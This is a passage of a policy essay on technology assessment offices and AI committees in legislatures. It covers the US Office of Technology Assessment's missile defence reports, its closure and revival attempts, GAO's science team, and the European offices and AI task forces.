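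As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft, including officials from the agencies concerned. The project team decided which criticisms to accept. The director then received the final draft with a memo explaining the main objections and how the team had answered them. The board took about two weeks to approve it. The missile defence report came out in September 1985, eighteen months after the board had authorised it and a little later than planned.

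The office's reports laid out options without recommending any. The 1985 report was meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, opponents in a debate could both cite the same report to support their positions.

### Ashton Carter's paper on space weapons

The office had begun a quicker study of missile defence in 1983, before any committee asked for one. It hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked at the office before and later became Secretary of Defense, to examine weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles from space. In November two senators, one from each party, asked the office to publish his work in time for a hearing the following April.

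*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) drew on "full access to classified information". Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed the office's security programme, had higher clearances than all but a handful of committee staff. Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. But he concluded that he could explain the subject fully without secrets, because the weapons relied on well-known physics and the plans for them were still so vague that classified details made little difference. Congress could be more confident in that conclusion because someone working for it had seen the details.

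Much of Carter's argument was about how easily the Soviet Union could respond. The space weapons were supposed to hit missiles while their engines were burning, and a modern American missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in less than a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. It would then still be inside the atmosphere, where some of the beams could not reach it. At the hearing in April 1984, John Gibbons, the office's director, read out large parts of the paper and appeared to agree that the chance of a successful defence with such weapons was "so remote" that policy should not depend on it.

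The Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions" and asked the office to withdraw Carter's paper. Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outside experts, who all advised him to keep it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, though he gave evidence for only one, the physicist Charles Townes. In the paper's acknowledgements, Carter thanked another of the three, the retired general Glenn Kent, for his help, so Kent was not a completely fresh reader.

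The office's handling of secrecy was harder to defend. Congressional staff who used classified material usually sent a draft to the agency concerned and asked it to mark anything secret. Sharfman and Carter instead showed the paper informally to an official in the Army's missile defence office. He warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the Strategic Defense Initiative's own office, but they did not ask either for clearance. A scientist at Livermore later said that the paper revealed previously unpublished ideas.

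Several senators asked the FBI to investigate, but the bureau said it needed a request from the office's board or one of the agencies. The Pentagon was reluctant to make one, partly because it would have had to identify the secret passages publicly. It is therefore hard to tell whether the paper did any harm. The office and the Pentagon began writing a standard procedure for clearing future reports.

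The paper also did not go through most of the checks that a full assessment did. As a background paper, it did not need the board's approval. Gibbons could spend up to $30,000 on a study without asking the board, and this one cost $29,700. The board received its copies the day before publication. Newspapers and politicians nevertheless quoted the paper as the official view of the office, or even of Congress.

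### The 1988 report and its missing chapters

The 1985 assessment was more cautious than Carter's paper, but the programme's supporters liked it little better. According to *Physics Today*, the American Institute of Physics' magazine, it concluded that following the Pentagon's funding plans would mean settling for immature technology in the early 1990s. Congress then used its spending law for 1986 to order a third study, with classified and public versions, on whether the defences could work and survive an attack. It specifically asked about the software.

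The resulting report, the office's *SDI* (1988), found that the first set of defences might be ready between 1995 and 2000 on very optimistic assumptions. They would destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the Soviet warheads in an attack. The office also pointed out that the programme had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such defences in space, when each might have a strong reason to attack the other's first.

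Its most famous finding was that software problems created a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure in a missile defence's first battle. The office defined catastrophic failure as the loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. It judged the risk to be this high because large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after engineers found and fixed faults over years of use, whereas the first full trial of a missile defence would be a nuclear war. Officials in the programme replied that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other weapons, including the Minuteman missile, without testing the complete system.

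The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* overstated the report's finding. The office had explained that by "significant" it meant a probability large enough to take seriously, not that the system would fail. The office became part of a political fight despite its careful wording.

The office had delivered the classified version of its missile defence report to Congress at the end of August 1987, and then spent seven months negotiating with the Defense Department over what the public could read. With help from the missile defence programme's staff, it rewrote the whole report so that both sides considered it unclassified. The department still refused to release the last three chapters, which covered ways an enemy could defeat or destroy the defences. The office published their tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions. In the preface, it complained that the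 decision gave adversaries no new information but that it "stifles rational public debate in the United States".

This was a fairly good outcome for Congress, because the members who needed the full analysis had it. It was worse for voters, who could read that the defences might not survive an attack but could not examine the reasoning.

It is hard to show that the three studies changed what Congress did. Congress gave the programme less money than the administration wanted, and *Physics Today* reported in January 1987 that it was now limited by what was "fiscally affordable and politically possible". This suggests the budget and politics mattered at least as much as the analysis. The studies did give members a technical case that came from neither the Pentagon nor its contractors, and Congress valued this enough to ask for more.

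### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. The fact sheet *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* from CSRL quotes Robert Filner, a Democratic congressman and historian of science, as saying that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "had to cut something" and that the office "didn't have much political support".

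In the debate, Republicans mainly argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's budget, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the General Accounting Office employed auditors, not scientists, and that the other agencies were already busy and likely to face cuts too. The House voted to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate Appropriations Committee thought a merger would damage the Service, and the plan failed. Congress provided $3.6 million to close the office, whose funding ended in February 1996.

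The complaints about speed were older and more justified. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". The office's supporters replied that it also gave briefings, testified and wrote short memos. Still, even people who liked the office complained that it was slow.

Critics had accused the office of bias since the 1970s. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977 because she thought Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it, while critics on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House. The missile defence studies made Republicans much more suspicious. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms said that the office was "obsessed" with proving Reagan's programme wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, said instead that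 the office could see the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so".

In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper appeared, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice chairman, worried that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that neutrality was the office's survival strategy. Unlike a president's advisers, who work for one person and can openly share that person's aims, the office worked for many committees whose leaders disagreed, and any of them might one day vote on its budget. This gave it good reason to avoid taking sides and to keep to its habit of listing options without recommending any.

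Critics doubted that the office was as neutral as it looked. Warner noted that Karas had already written a book arguing that space lasers would not protect the country, and he counted about four opponents of missile defence for every supporter on the 1985 advisory panel. Richard Sclove, who favoured more public involvement in technology assessment, objected more fundamentally that analysts make value judgements whenever they decide what to study and how to frame it, so a claim to objectivity can mislead readers.

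The critics had a reasonable point that the office published Carter's paper with too little review. But they did not show that the paper's main conclusions were wrong. A panel of people who understand a technology may also well contain more sceptics than believers. Warner himself praised the office's quality controls and wanted Congress to reform the office. He suggested, for example, that the board approve every publication and that agencies' comments appear alongside the reports.

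Bimber's argument helps explain how the office lasted two decades, but neutrality did not prevent its closure in 1995. The office made few enemies because both sides could quote its reports, but neither side lost much when the reports stopped. It mainly served committee chairs, and many of the chairs who had requested its studies were Democrats who lost their positions after the 1994 election. The board's even split between the parties gave the new majority equal control of the office but no reason to want that control. The House did not even appoint its members to the board in 1995.

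### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. Members proposed restoring the funding as early as 2003 or 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). Congress instead paid the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, to try some technology assessments, and that work grew into a permanent science team.

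Congress came closest to reviving the office in 2019, when the House included $6 million for it in a spending bill. That was less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation, and the final law left the money out. A separate House bill would have renamed the office, directed it to work faster and let any member request a study. It had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019).

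Congress had also paid the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, to review whether it needed a new source of scientific advice. The Academy's 2019 report found that members wanted more personal advice from experts, and a summary by the American Institute of Physics describes a "modest gap" in help finding leading specialists to consult or call as witnesses. The Academy recommended strengthening the two existing agencies and creating a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. It did not consider reviving the old office, because Congress had spent years building up the Government Accountability Office's abilities, so supporters of a revival could fairly say that the review had not settled the question.

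The Academy's idea returned in July 2026 in a draft bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, an adviser with a five-year term would answer questions from any member or committee, hold monthly briefings and lend staff to committees, and could help committees recruit their own experts. Agencies would have to provide information on request unless a law prohibited it, an exception that would probably limit access to secrets. The draft's weaknesses include the lack of a bipartisan board and a provision allowing either chamber to dismiss the adviser with a single resolution. Technology industry leaders would contribute to the monthly briefings, so the adviser would need a way to ensure that members also heard from the industry's critics.

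On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to rebuild the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. The bill specified no funding, and only about two months remained in that Congress. In the sponsors' statement (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026), Representative Sean Casten said he could judge energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity.

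A few Republicans have supported reviving the office. Senator Thom Tillis joined a Democrat on a similar bill in 2023, and Jay Obernolte is a sponsor of the 2026 one. Even so, the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes remaining doubts among conservatives about whether the old model worked and about its political reputation. Supporters also have to show that members would use the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members get into the habit of bringing it their questions early.

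### Long reports and short ones

A report that takes one to two years would come too late to help with many questions about frontier AI. The 1988 study took almost two years, followed by another seven months of argument over secrecy. An AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period, so a committee asking whether one of those models was safe to release would get its answer long after the release.

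Some questions stay relevant for longer, though. Carter admitted that the leading ideas for space weapons were likely to change, so he concentrated on shared properties that were unlikely to. The office's warning about software that nobody could test under realistic conditions also did not depend on any one design. A long study of AI could similarly examine how well safety tests predict a model's behaviour in use, or what an inspector would need to see at a company. Legislators writing a law that may stay in force for twenty years can reasonably wait a year for such a study.

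Shorter work would suit questions about particular models and events. Before a hearing, a few analysts could spend two weeks reading a company's published test results and give members a short memo on what the tests covered, which claims the results support and what to ask the witnesses. After an accident, they could tell members within days what investigators knew and which explanations were plausible. They could also update a long report every few months instead of starting a new one.

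Carter's paper took months rather than years partly because it had no advisory panel, board approval or formal security check, and the trouble over it showed the risks of working that quickly. A new office could keep some of those protections without much delay. It could appoint a standing panel of outside experts, some with clearances, to read drafts at short notice. It could label quick papers as preliminary and publish the company's or agency's objections with them. The office and the agencies should also agree on a procedure for classified material, with deadlines, before any dispute arises.

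The 2026 bill's plan to borrow staff for a year would bring in people with recent experience, but many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, and those who expect to return may hesitate to criticise them. A year is also a short time to obtain a clearance and learn how Congress works. Borrowed specialists would probably be most useful alongside permanent staff who could check their work and remember what earlier specialists had found.

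An AI committee could help such an office by regularly asking it questions. It might request a short briefing every month and a long study every year, and give the minority an equal right to choose topics. The OTA had to keep persuading busy chairs that they needed it, but a committee that dealt with AI every week would already need technical answers.

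## The technology assessment offices legislatures have today

Several legislatures still have offices like the one Congress closed in 1995. In the United States, the science team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is now about as large as that office was. Britain, Germany and France have smaller offices. Parliamentary staff write the British office's briefings, a research institute runs the German office under contract, and French legislators lead their office's studies themselves. All these offices can explain AI to legislators, but none has a general right to see AI developers' internal records.

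### How the American team works

GAO began technology assessments in 2002 and created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. The team had 49 people that year and a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO planned to spend $15 million on the team in 2020, according to Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019). The team was then less than half its projected 2025 size.

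An AI committee could expect less help than these numbers suggest. The team covers all of science, including microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. A 15-person Innovation Lab provides hands-on AI expertise, and GAO's cybersecurity team can also help, but many other committees want their time too.

GAO has responded to the old complaint about slow reports by offering several products. Its experts can answer a member's question, comment on a draft bill or help prepare a hearing in as little as 24 hours, and they gave more than 90 such consultations in 2024. A two-page introduction to a technology, called a Science & Tech Spotlight, takes about three months. Full assessments take longer, though GAO has started writing shorter ones on fast-moving subjects such as generative AI.

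Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, estimates that work Congress requests or orders takes up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources. GAO's science team has more freedom and often starts an assessment itself if several committees are likely to want it. For example, it addressed a 2021 study of quantum computing to four committees and four individual members. This suits AI, which many committees oversee, but a study that GAO chose to do may have no committee waiting for it.

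GAO therefore works hard to find readers. Its science staff contact every new member's office and hold weekly information sessions in a House office building. Senior officials also act as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee, a group the old office seldom dealt with directly.

The effect of this advice is harder to judge. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) credits GAO's team with influencing the CHIPS and Science Act, a $280 billion package to support American research and chip manufacturing. GAO's experts compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees privately, and the magazine found many of their recommendations in the final law. But a list that long probably included some options legislators were already considering. GAO also told Congress in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific advice that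 the National Academy of Public Administration had found in 2019. This self-assessment relied heavily on how much GAO had published.

### Access to records

GAO can see more than most expert offices because it is an auditor. Federal law requires agencies to give the comptroller general, who heads GAO, information about their activities and spending. If an agency refuses, GAO can take three steps:

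1. It sends a written request to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to hand over the record or explain the refusal.
2. If the agency still refuses, GAO can report this to the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, GAO can sue the agency in federal court.

GAO cannot, however, sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit over some internal deliberations and law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

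GAO may struggle to get records even if none of the exceptions applies. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy policy group he led, but a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO had suffered no injury of its own. GAO did not appeal. An AI committee that relied on GAO to get agency records would still need to be ready to issue subpoenas itself.

GAO has much weaker rights to private companies' records. It can usually examine a contractor's records about a federal contract, and it can subpoena a private record only if a law or agreement already entitles it to see that record. GAO could ask the Pentagon how it tested an AI model it bought, and ask the developer for records directly related to the purchase. It could not normally demand the developer's tests of a model the government had not bought.

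### What GAO has published on AI

Brown lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles, including three on generative AI and others on medicine, cybersecurity and natural disaster forecasting. None of the titles mentions safety tests of frontier models, which an AI committee would probably ask about first.

GAO's 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment is a good example of what legislators can learn from this work. It found that training and running the models can use a lot of electricity and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. It also described five risks to people, including unsafe systems and weak cybersecurity. GAO could not say definitively how serious these risks were, because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information.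 One of its policy options was to improve data collection and reporting.

The assessment gave legislators no reliable figure for AI's water use, but it explained why nobody could supply one and what a law might do about it. It also shows how a lack of access limits what experts can do. More scientists at GAO could have analysed the public evidence more thoroughly, but they could not have made the companies disclose anything.

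The two-page papers cover simpler questions. A 2024 Spotlight on deepfakes, which are videos, sound recordings or images manipulated with AI, warned that detection software had limited effectiveness outside the laboratory. It also said that watermarks and similar methods might slow the spread of disinformation but had their own problems, and that people might keep sharing a video even after it was identified as fake. A senator drafting a bill to label deepfakes could learn in ten minutes that labels alone would probably not be enough.

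GAO has also published an accountability framework for the government's own use of AI. A committee could use it as a starting point for questions to an agency.

### The British, German and French offices

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology serves both Houses of Parliament. It is best known for four-page briefings called POSTnotes, which usually take a few months to produce. Its staff, often with help from visiting doctoral students, read the research and interview specialists, and outside experts then review the draft. A board of MPs, peers and scientists oversees the choice of topics. The briefings summarise the evidence without recommending a policy. The office cannot demand records, so it depends on published work and what people agree to tell it.

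In Germany, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the Bundestag's technology assessment office since 1990 under multi-year contracts. Committees and party groups suggest topics, and legislators, one from each party group, choose among them by consensus. The contract gives the Bundestag access to a large research institute and keeps the analysts at some distance from party politics. But the need for consensus could prevent studies of divisive subjects. The office's main studies often take more than a year, although it published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released the chatbot.

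France's parliamentary office for scientific and technological choices consists of 18 members of the National Assembly and 18 senators. Members lead each study themselves, with help from a small staff, and sign its recommendations. Two senators and a deputy, drawn from the Socialists, the conservative Republicans and the far-right National Rally, wrote the office's November 2024 report on AI. Legislators who have spent months questioning researchers can explain the subject to their colleagues with some authority. But the work takes a lot of their time, and they are less likely than career analysts to set aside their political views.

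The French office also has the strongest formal powers of the three. Members leading a study can inspect state bodies and demand their documents, except those on defence, foreign affairs or security. If they run into difficulties, they can ask for the powers of a parliamentary inquiry for up to six months, which would let them summon a company's executives. An AI committee's experts could use a similar arrangement, relying on voluntary cooperation most of the time and asking for stronger powers when a developer refused.

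| Office | Who does the work | Who chooses the topics | Usual speed | Access to information that is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: GAO's science team | Permanent staff | Committees, Congress by law, or GAO itself | From a day for a consultation to months or longer for a study | A legal right to most agency records, and to some contractors' records |
| Britain | Parliamentary staff and visiting researchers | A board of legislators and outside experts | A few months | Voluntary only |
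| Germany | A research institute under contract | A cross-party group, by consensus | Often more than a year | Voluntary only |
| France | Legislators, with a small staff | Parliament's leaders, committees or groups of members | Months to more than a year | State bodies' records, except on defence, foreign affairs and security |

The European Parliament combines parts of these models. A panel of its members chooses the subjects, and parliamentary staff often commission the studies from outside researchers.

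### Disputes over GAO's budget

GAO enforces a 1974 law that restricts the president's power to withhold money Congress has approved, and it has repeatedly accused the Trump administration of breaking that law. In September 2026 it said the cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan", according to Krawzak's *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026). The dispute threatens the science team's funding, though it has little to do with science.

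In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget nearly in half, while the Senate committee voted to keep it at $811.9 million, as Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025) reported. Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* warned that the House plan put about 2,200 jobs at risk and could end GAO's technology assessments. Congress adopted the Senate figure.

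The House committee tried again in May 2026, voting 34 to 28 to give GAO $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, estimated that GAO could lose more than 1,000 staff as a result. In November Senate Republicans proposed the $860 million GAO had asked for. Temporary funding for the government was due to run out on 11 December. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that appropriators expected to leave some spending bills for the next Congress.

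Even the Senate's figure of $860 million would leave GAO with 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year, because its costs have risen while its funding has stayed flat.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more allies than the Office of Technology Assessment had, because it regularly works for the leaders of over 90 percent of standing committees. This probably makes GAO's science team harder to abolish. But because the team is part of a large auditing agency, it could also lose funding over a dispute about an audit it had no part in.

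### The dispute over GAO's next head

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a 15-year term, which should protect the office from changes in party control. When the post becomes vacant, a 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nomination.

The commission has not always agreed on whom to recommend. It sent Ronald Reagan a joint list of eight names in 1981, but in the next two searches Republicans and Democrats sent separate lists after interviewing candidates together. In the first of those searches, Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists.

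In November 2026, Senate Republicans skipped the bipartisan commission that recommends candidates to head the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Gene Dodaro's term as head of the GAO had ended almost a year earlier, and Democrats were about to take control of the Senate. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, reports that Republican committee staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could submit a list, as both parties had done before.

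President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped run and said he was not "a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*, 2026). The committee approved him, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, kept him out of a Senate group vote on several nominees (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) quotes an account of his reasons on 2 December. Tillis said he objected to how the White House had bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself.

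The appointment matters for AI because the budget office directs how agencies use AI. Caputo cites an April 2025 memorandum from the office telling agencies to accelerate their use of AI. The office also publishes the government's inventory of AI systems. Under Ueland, GAO would audit policies from his former office. He might do this fairly, but legislators who distrusted him could discount GAO's findings for the next 15 years. A long term protects an independent head from political pressure, but it also makes a disputed appointment harder to correct.

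### Recruiting technical staff

No legislature can match what AI developers pay. GAO's 2027 budget request includes about $233,000 in personnel costs for each full-time position, and leading developers can offer experienced researchers several times that, often mostly in shares.

Someone who checks a company's safety tests needs to know statistics, how models tend to fail, and how a developer might make a weak result look good, but does not need to be able to build a frontier model. Universities and independent testing groups also employ people with these skills, at salaries closer to what a legislature can pay. Some specialists will accept lower pay for secure, interesting work, as the long-serving staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation do.

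Permanent staff can also consult outsiders. GAO (2022) reported that it had used 280 experts in 19 technology assessments, or about 15 per assessment. This is a cheap way to get specialised knowledge, but many AI experts work for developers, own shares in them or receive research funding from them. A committee should therefore ask outside advisers to disclose these interests before they comment on a draft.

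Fellowships bring specialists into congressional offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a programme for scientists since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. Outside organisations normally pay the fellows, so an office with little money can still get an expert. Many fellows later take permanent jobs in government.

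Donors who fund fellowships can influence which experts legislators hear from. Critics have raised this concern about AI fellowships whose funders have strong opinions on AI policy or financial ties to developers. A committee could publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from matters in which their funder has a financial interest. A rule about funders' opinions is harder to write, so the committee would do better to take fellows from several programmes with different funders.

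Agencies also lend their own experts to committees. An engineer from a government testing institute could be very useful because they would already know how the tests worked and might have a security clearance. But they would eventually return to the agency, where managers would decide their next promotion. Borrowed staff can therefore safely explain an agency's methods, but someone else should judge whether the agency did its job well.

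People from AI developers raise a similar problem, especially if they still own shares worth more than years of government pay. The committee could require them to sell the shares or stay out of any work that affects the company. It should also know when its staff start negotiating for a job with a developer. But very strict rules would discourage good candidates, and permanent staff who have never worked for a developer may be the simplest safeguard.

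### AI tools for oversight staff

Brown told senators that GAO would use more AI in its audits, partly because it would have fewer people, and that it would need new equipment and training to do so. GAO shares its experience with other congressional agencies through a Legislative Branch AI Working Group and expects some of its tools could be useful to them.

Searching and comparing documents would be an obvious use. In the Senate's study of CIA detention, a good search tool could have found many of the relevant passages sooner, although people would still have had to interpret them.

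Caputo thinks existing systems for finding, summarising and classifying documents are good enough to start with, provided someone tests them for each purpose. He also proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI they use in official decisions, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and version history. A committee's software could then flag any agency that installed a new version without retesting it. The software could only check what the agency had recorded, so staff would still need to inspect some systems themselves.

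Staff would also have to check the tools' work, because AI models can misread a document or invent a quotation. A member who repeated such a mistake at a hearing would embarrass the committee and help the witness. Before anyone used a finding in public, a staff member should read the original passage and some of the surrounding text.

The committee would also face a conflict of interest if it used a model made by a company it was investigating. The model's output might present its maker's conduct too favourably, and if staff sent their questions to the company's servers, the company might learn what they were looking for. To reduce both risks, the committee could run a different developer's model on its own computers and compare some of the results with those of a second model. It would need a system approved for classified files to process them.

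## Parliamentary committees and task forces on AI

Since 2017 several legislatures have set up bodies to study AI, nearly all of them temporary. These bodies heard from hundreds of specialists and published long reports, but most could not compel witnesses or send bills to the floor, and they disbanded around the time their members had learned the subject. Finland has a permanent committee that deals with AI among other long-term questions, but it has few formal powers. In the United States, the Senate held nine closed forums on AI in 2023, and critics were still objecting to the secrecy in November 2026.

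| Body | Term | Members | Powers | Output | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Study Commission on AI | 2018 to 2020 | 19 legislators and 19 outside experts | Could study and recommend | A report of about 800 pages | An older permanent committee kept the subject |
| European Parliament's special committee on AI | 2020 to 2022 | 33 legislators | Could study and recommend | A report that the full Parliament endorsed | Its chair helped negotiate the EU's AI Act |
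| US Senate's AI Insight Forums | September to December 2023 | Four host senators and more than 150 guests | None | A 31-page "roadmap" | Suggestions for the ordinary committees |
| US House task force on AI | February to December 2024 | 24 legislators | Could study and recommend | 66 findings and 89 recommendations | Bills sponsored by former members |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | 17 legislators | Sets its own agenda and drafts Parliament's reply to a government report | Several studies in each parliamentary term | Still at work |

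### Germany's commission of legislators and experts

The Bundestag set up its Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Study commissions examine broad subjects and advise the chamber but, unlike committees of inquiry, can't compel witnesses. MIRMI's *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, a notice from a Munich robotics institute, gives the membership as 19 politicians and 19 experts. The experts were full members who helped write the conclusions, an unusual way to address the shortage of technical knowledge among legislators.

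According to the German Bundestag's (2020) summary of the commission's final report, six project groups studied business, government, health, work and education, transport, and the media. The group on government had a subgroup for public safety, national security and IT security. All the members then wrote the general chapters on subjects such as data and law.

The commission worked fairly openly. It published the experts' presentations and a summary of each project group's findings, and in spring 2020 it opened a website where citizens could discuss the work with members. It took questions from the public when it presented its results by livestream that September. By then it had moved most of its meetings online and cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland because of the pandemic.

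The final report appeared in October 2020. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a statement for the Social Democrats, Röspel (2020) recalled two years of debate, analysis and occasional quarrels among the 38 members. In one quarrel, eight legislators from the Christian Democratic group, the largest in the governing coalition, rejected the commission's recommendations on data, and six of the experts signed the same dissent. The commission was evidently willing to contradict the main governing party. But the Bundestag's party groups choose the experts for these commissions, and the dissent suggests that some experts sided with the group that had chosen them. A legislature that wants neutral technical advice would do better to get it from staff whom no single party has picked.

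Most of the recommendations concerned how Germany could use AI well, through better access to data, common technical standards, spaces for trying out new systems, and a joint European strategy. The commission had little reason to ask how a legislature could examine a powerful unreleased model, because few people were discussing such models in 2018. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the commission had finished, too late for it to revise its report. The Bundestag's permanent committee on digital policy, which dates from 2014, still covered AI, but the commission's 19 experts no longer took part.

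### The European Parliament's special committee

The European Parliament decided in June 2020 to create a special committee on "artificial intelligence in a digital age", as Niestadt (2022) recounts for the Parliament's research service. The committee started work that September, according to *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022). Its task was to study AI's effects on the European economy, compare other countries' approaches and suggest what the EU should do next.

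The committee adopted its final report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to two, with six abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*. The full Parliament endorsed the non-binding recommendations in May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. IEU Monitoring (2022) reports that members worried about risks to privacy and other rights, but also thought that the EU had fallen behind and that undemocratic countries might set global technical standards.

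By that time the Parliament was already working on a binding law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, halfway through the special committee's term. The bill went to the permanent committees on the internal market and civil liberties because a special committee cannot handle legislation. The special committee therefore spent its last year studying AI while other members prepared to legislate on it.

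Some of the committee's knowledge carried over into work on the AI Act. Its chair, Dragoş Tudorache, had spent eighteen months hearing evidence on AI before he helped write the law as one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators. No rule required this continuity, however, and Tudorache left the Parliament at the 2024 election.

After that election the two permanent committees formed a joint working group to monitor how the Commission and national governments applied the Act. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, became one of its two chairs. The group has no powers of its own. Its advantage over the special committee is that its members sit on the committees that would handle any amendment to the Act, so they can act on problems they find. But the group monitors only how the Act is applied, so a danger the Act does not cover could easily fall outside its work.

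### British inquiries

Britain has relied on single inquiries. The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in 2017, which reported in April 2018 and then closed. Another Lords committee studied AI in weapons in 2023. The Lords' permanent Liaison Committee can return to an old report and ask ministers what they have done about it, which is a sensible way to limit the loss when a temporary committee ends. It did so for the 2018 report in December 2020. One follow-up in two and a half years is little oversight for a subject like AI, though more than most temporary bodies get.

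The House of Commons gave AI to its permanent science and technology committee, which published its final report on AI governance in May 2024. The members were concerned that the British government's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, might have been unable to test some developers' models before release, and they asked the government to name any developer that had refused. A standing overseer should ask this kind of question, but Parliament dissolved for a general election two days after the report was published. The committee continued under the new Parliament, with a new chair and mostly new members.

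### The House task force and its recommendations

US House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created a task force on AI in February 2024. Fox News reported that Johnson wanted members who knew about AI and came from the committees that could claim jurisdiction over it. The two leaders appointed twelve members from each party, with Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. A small group with members from many committees was a reasonable way to get around the House's divided jurisdiction over AI, at least for studying it.

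The task force delivered its 273-page report, which covered fifteen subjects from national security to farming, on 17 December 2024. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024) notes that the members had consulted the committees of jurisdiction. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) points out that delivering the report ended the task force's work. No member was responsible for checking a year later which of the 89 recommendations Congress had followed.

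Its proposal for a permanent National AI Research Resource had strong support. This programme gives university researchers computing power that they could not otherwise afford. A group of senators endorsed the CREATE AI Act, which would write the programme into law, in May 2024, but Congress still had not passed it by January 2026. That month, Obernolte said in a hearing statement published by the House Science Committee that the Trump administration supported continuing the programme. Researchers could keep using it, but without a law, a later administration could end it more easily.

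The task force also wanted Congress to strengthen the science of testing AI. Obernolte planned a bill to give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. In January 2026, thirteen months after the report, he described the bill as "forthcoming". A congressional AI committee would probably depend on this centre more than on any other agency, so the centre's legal basis matters.

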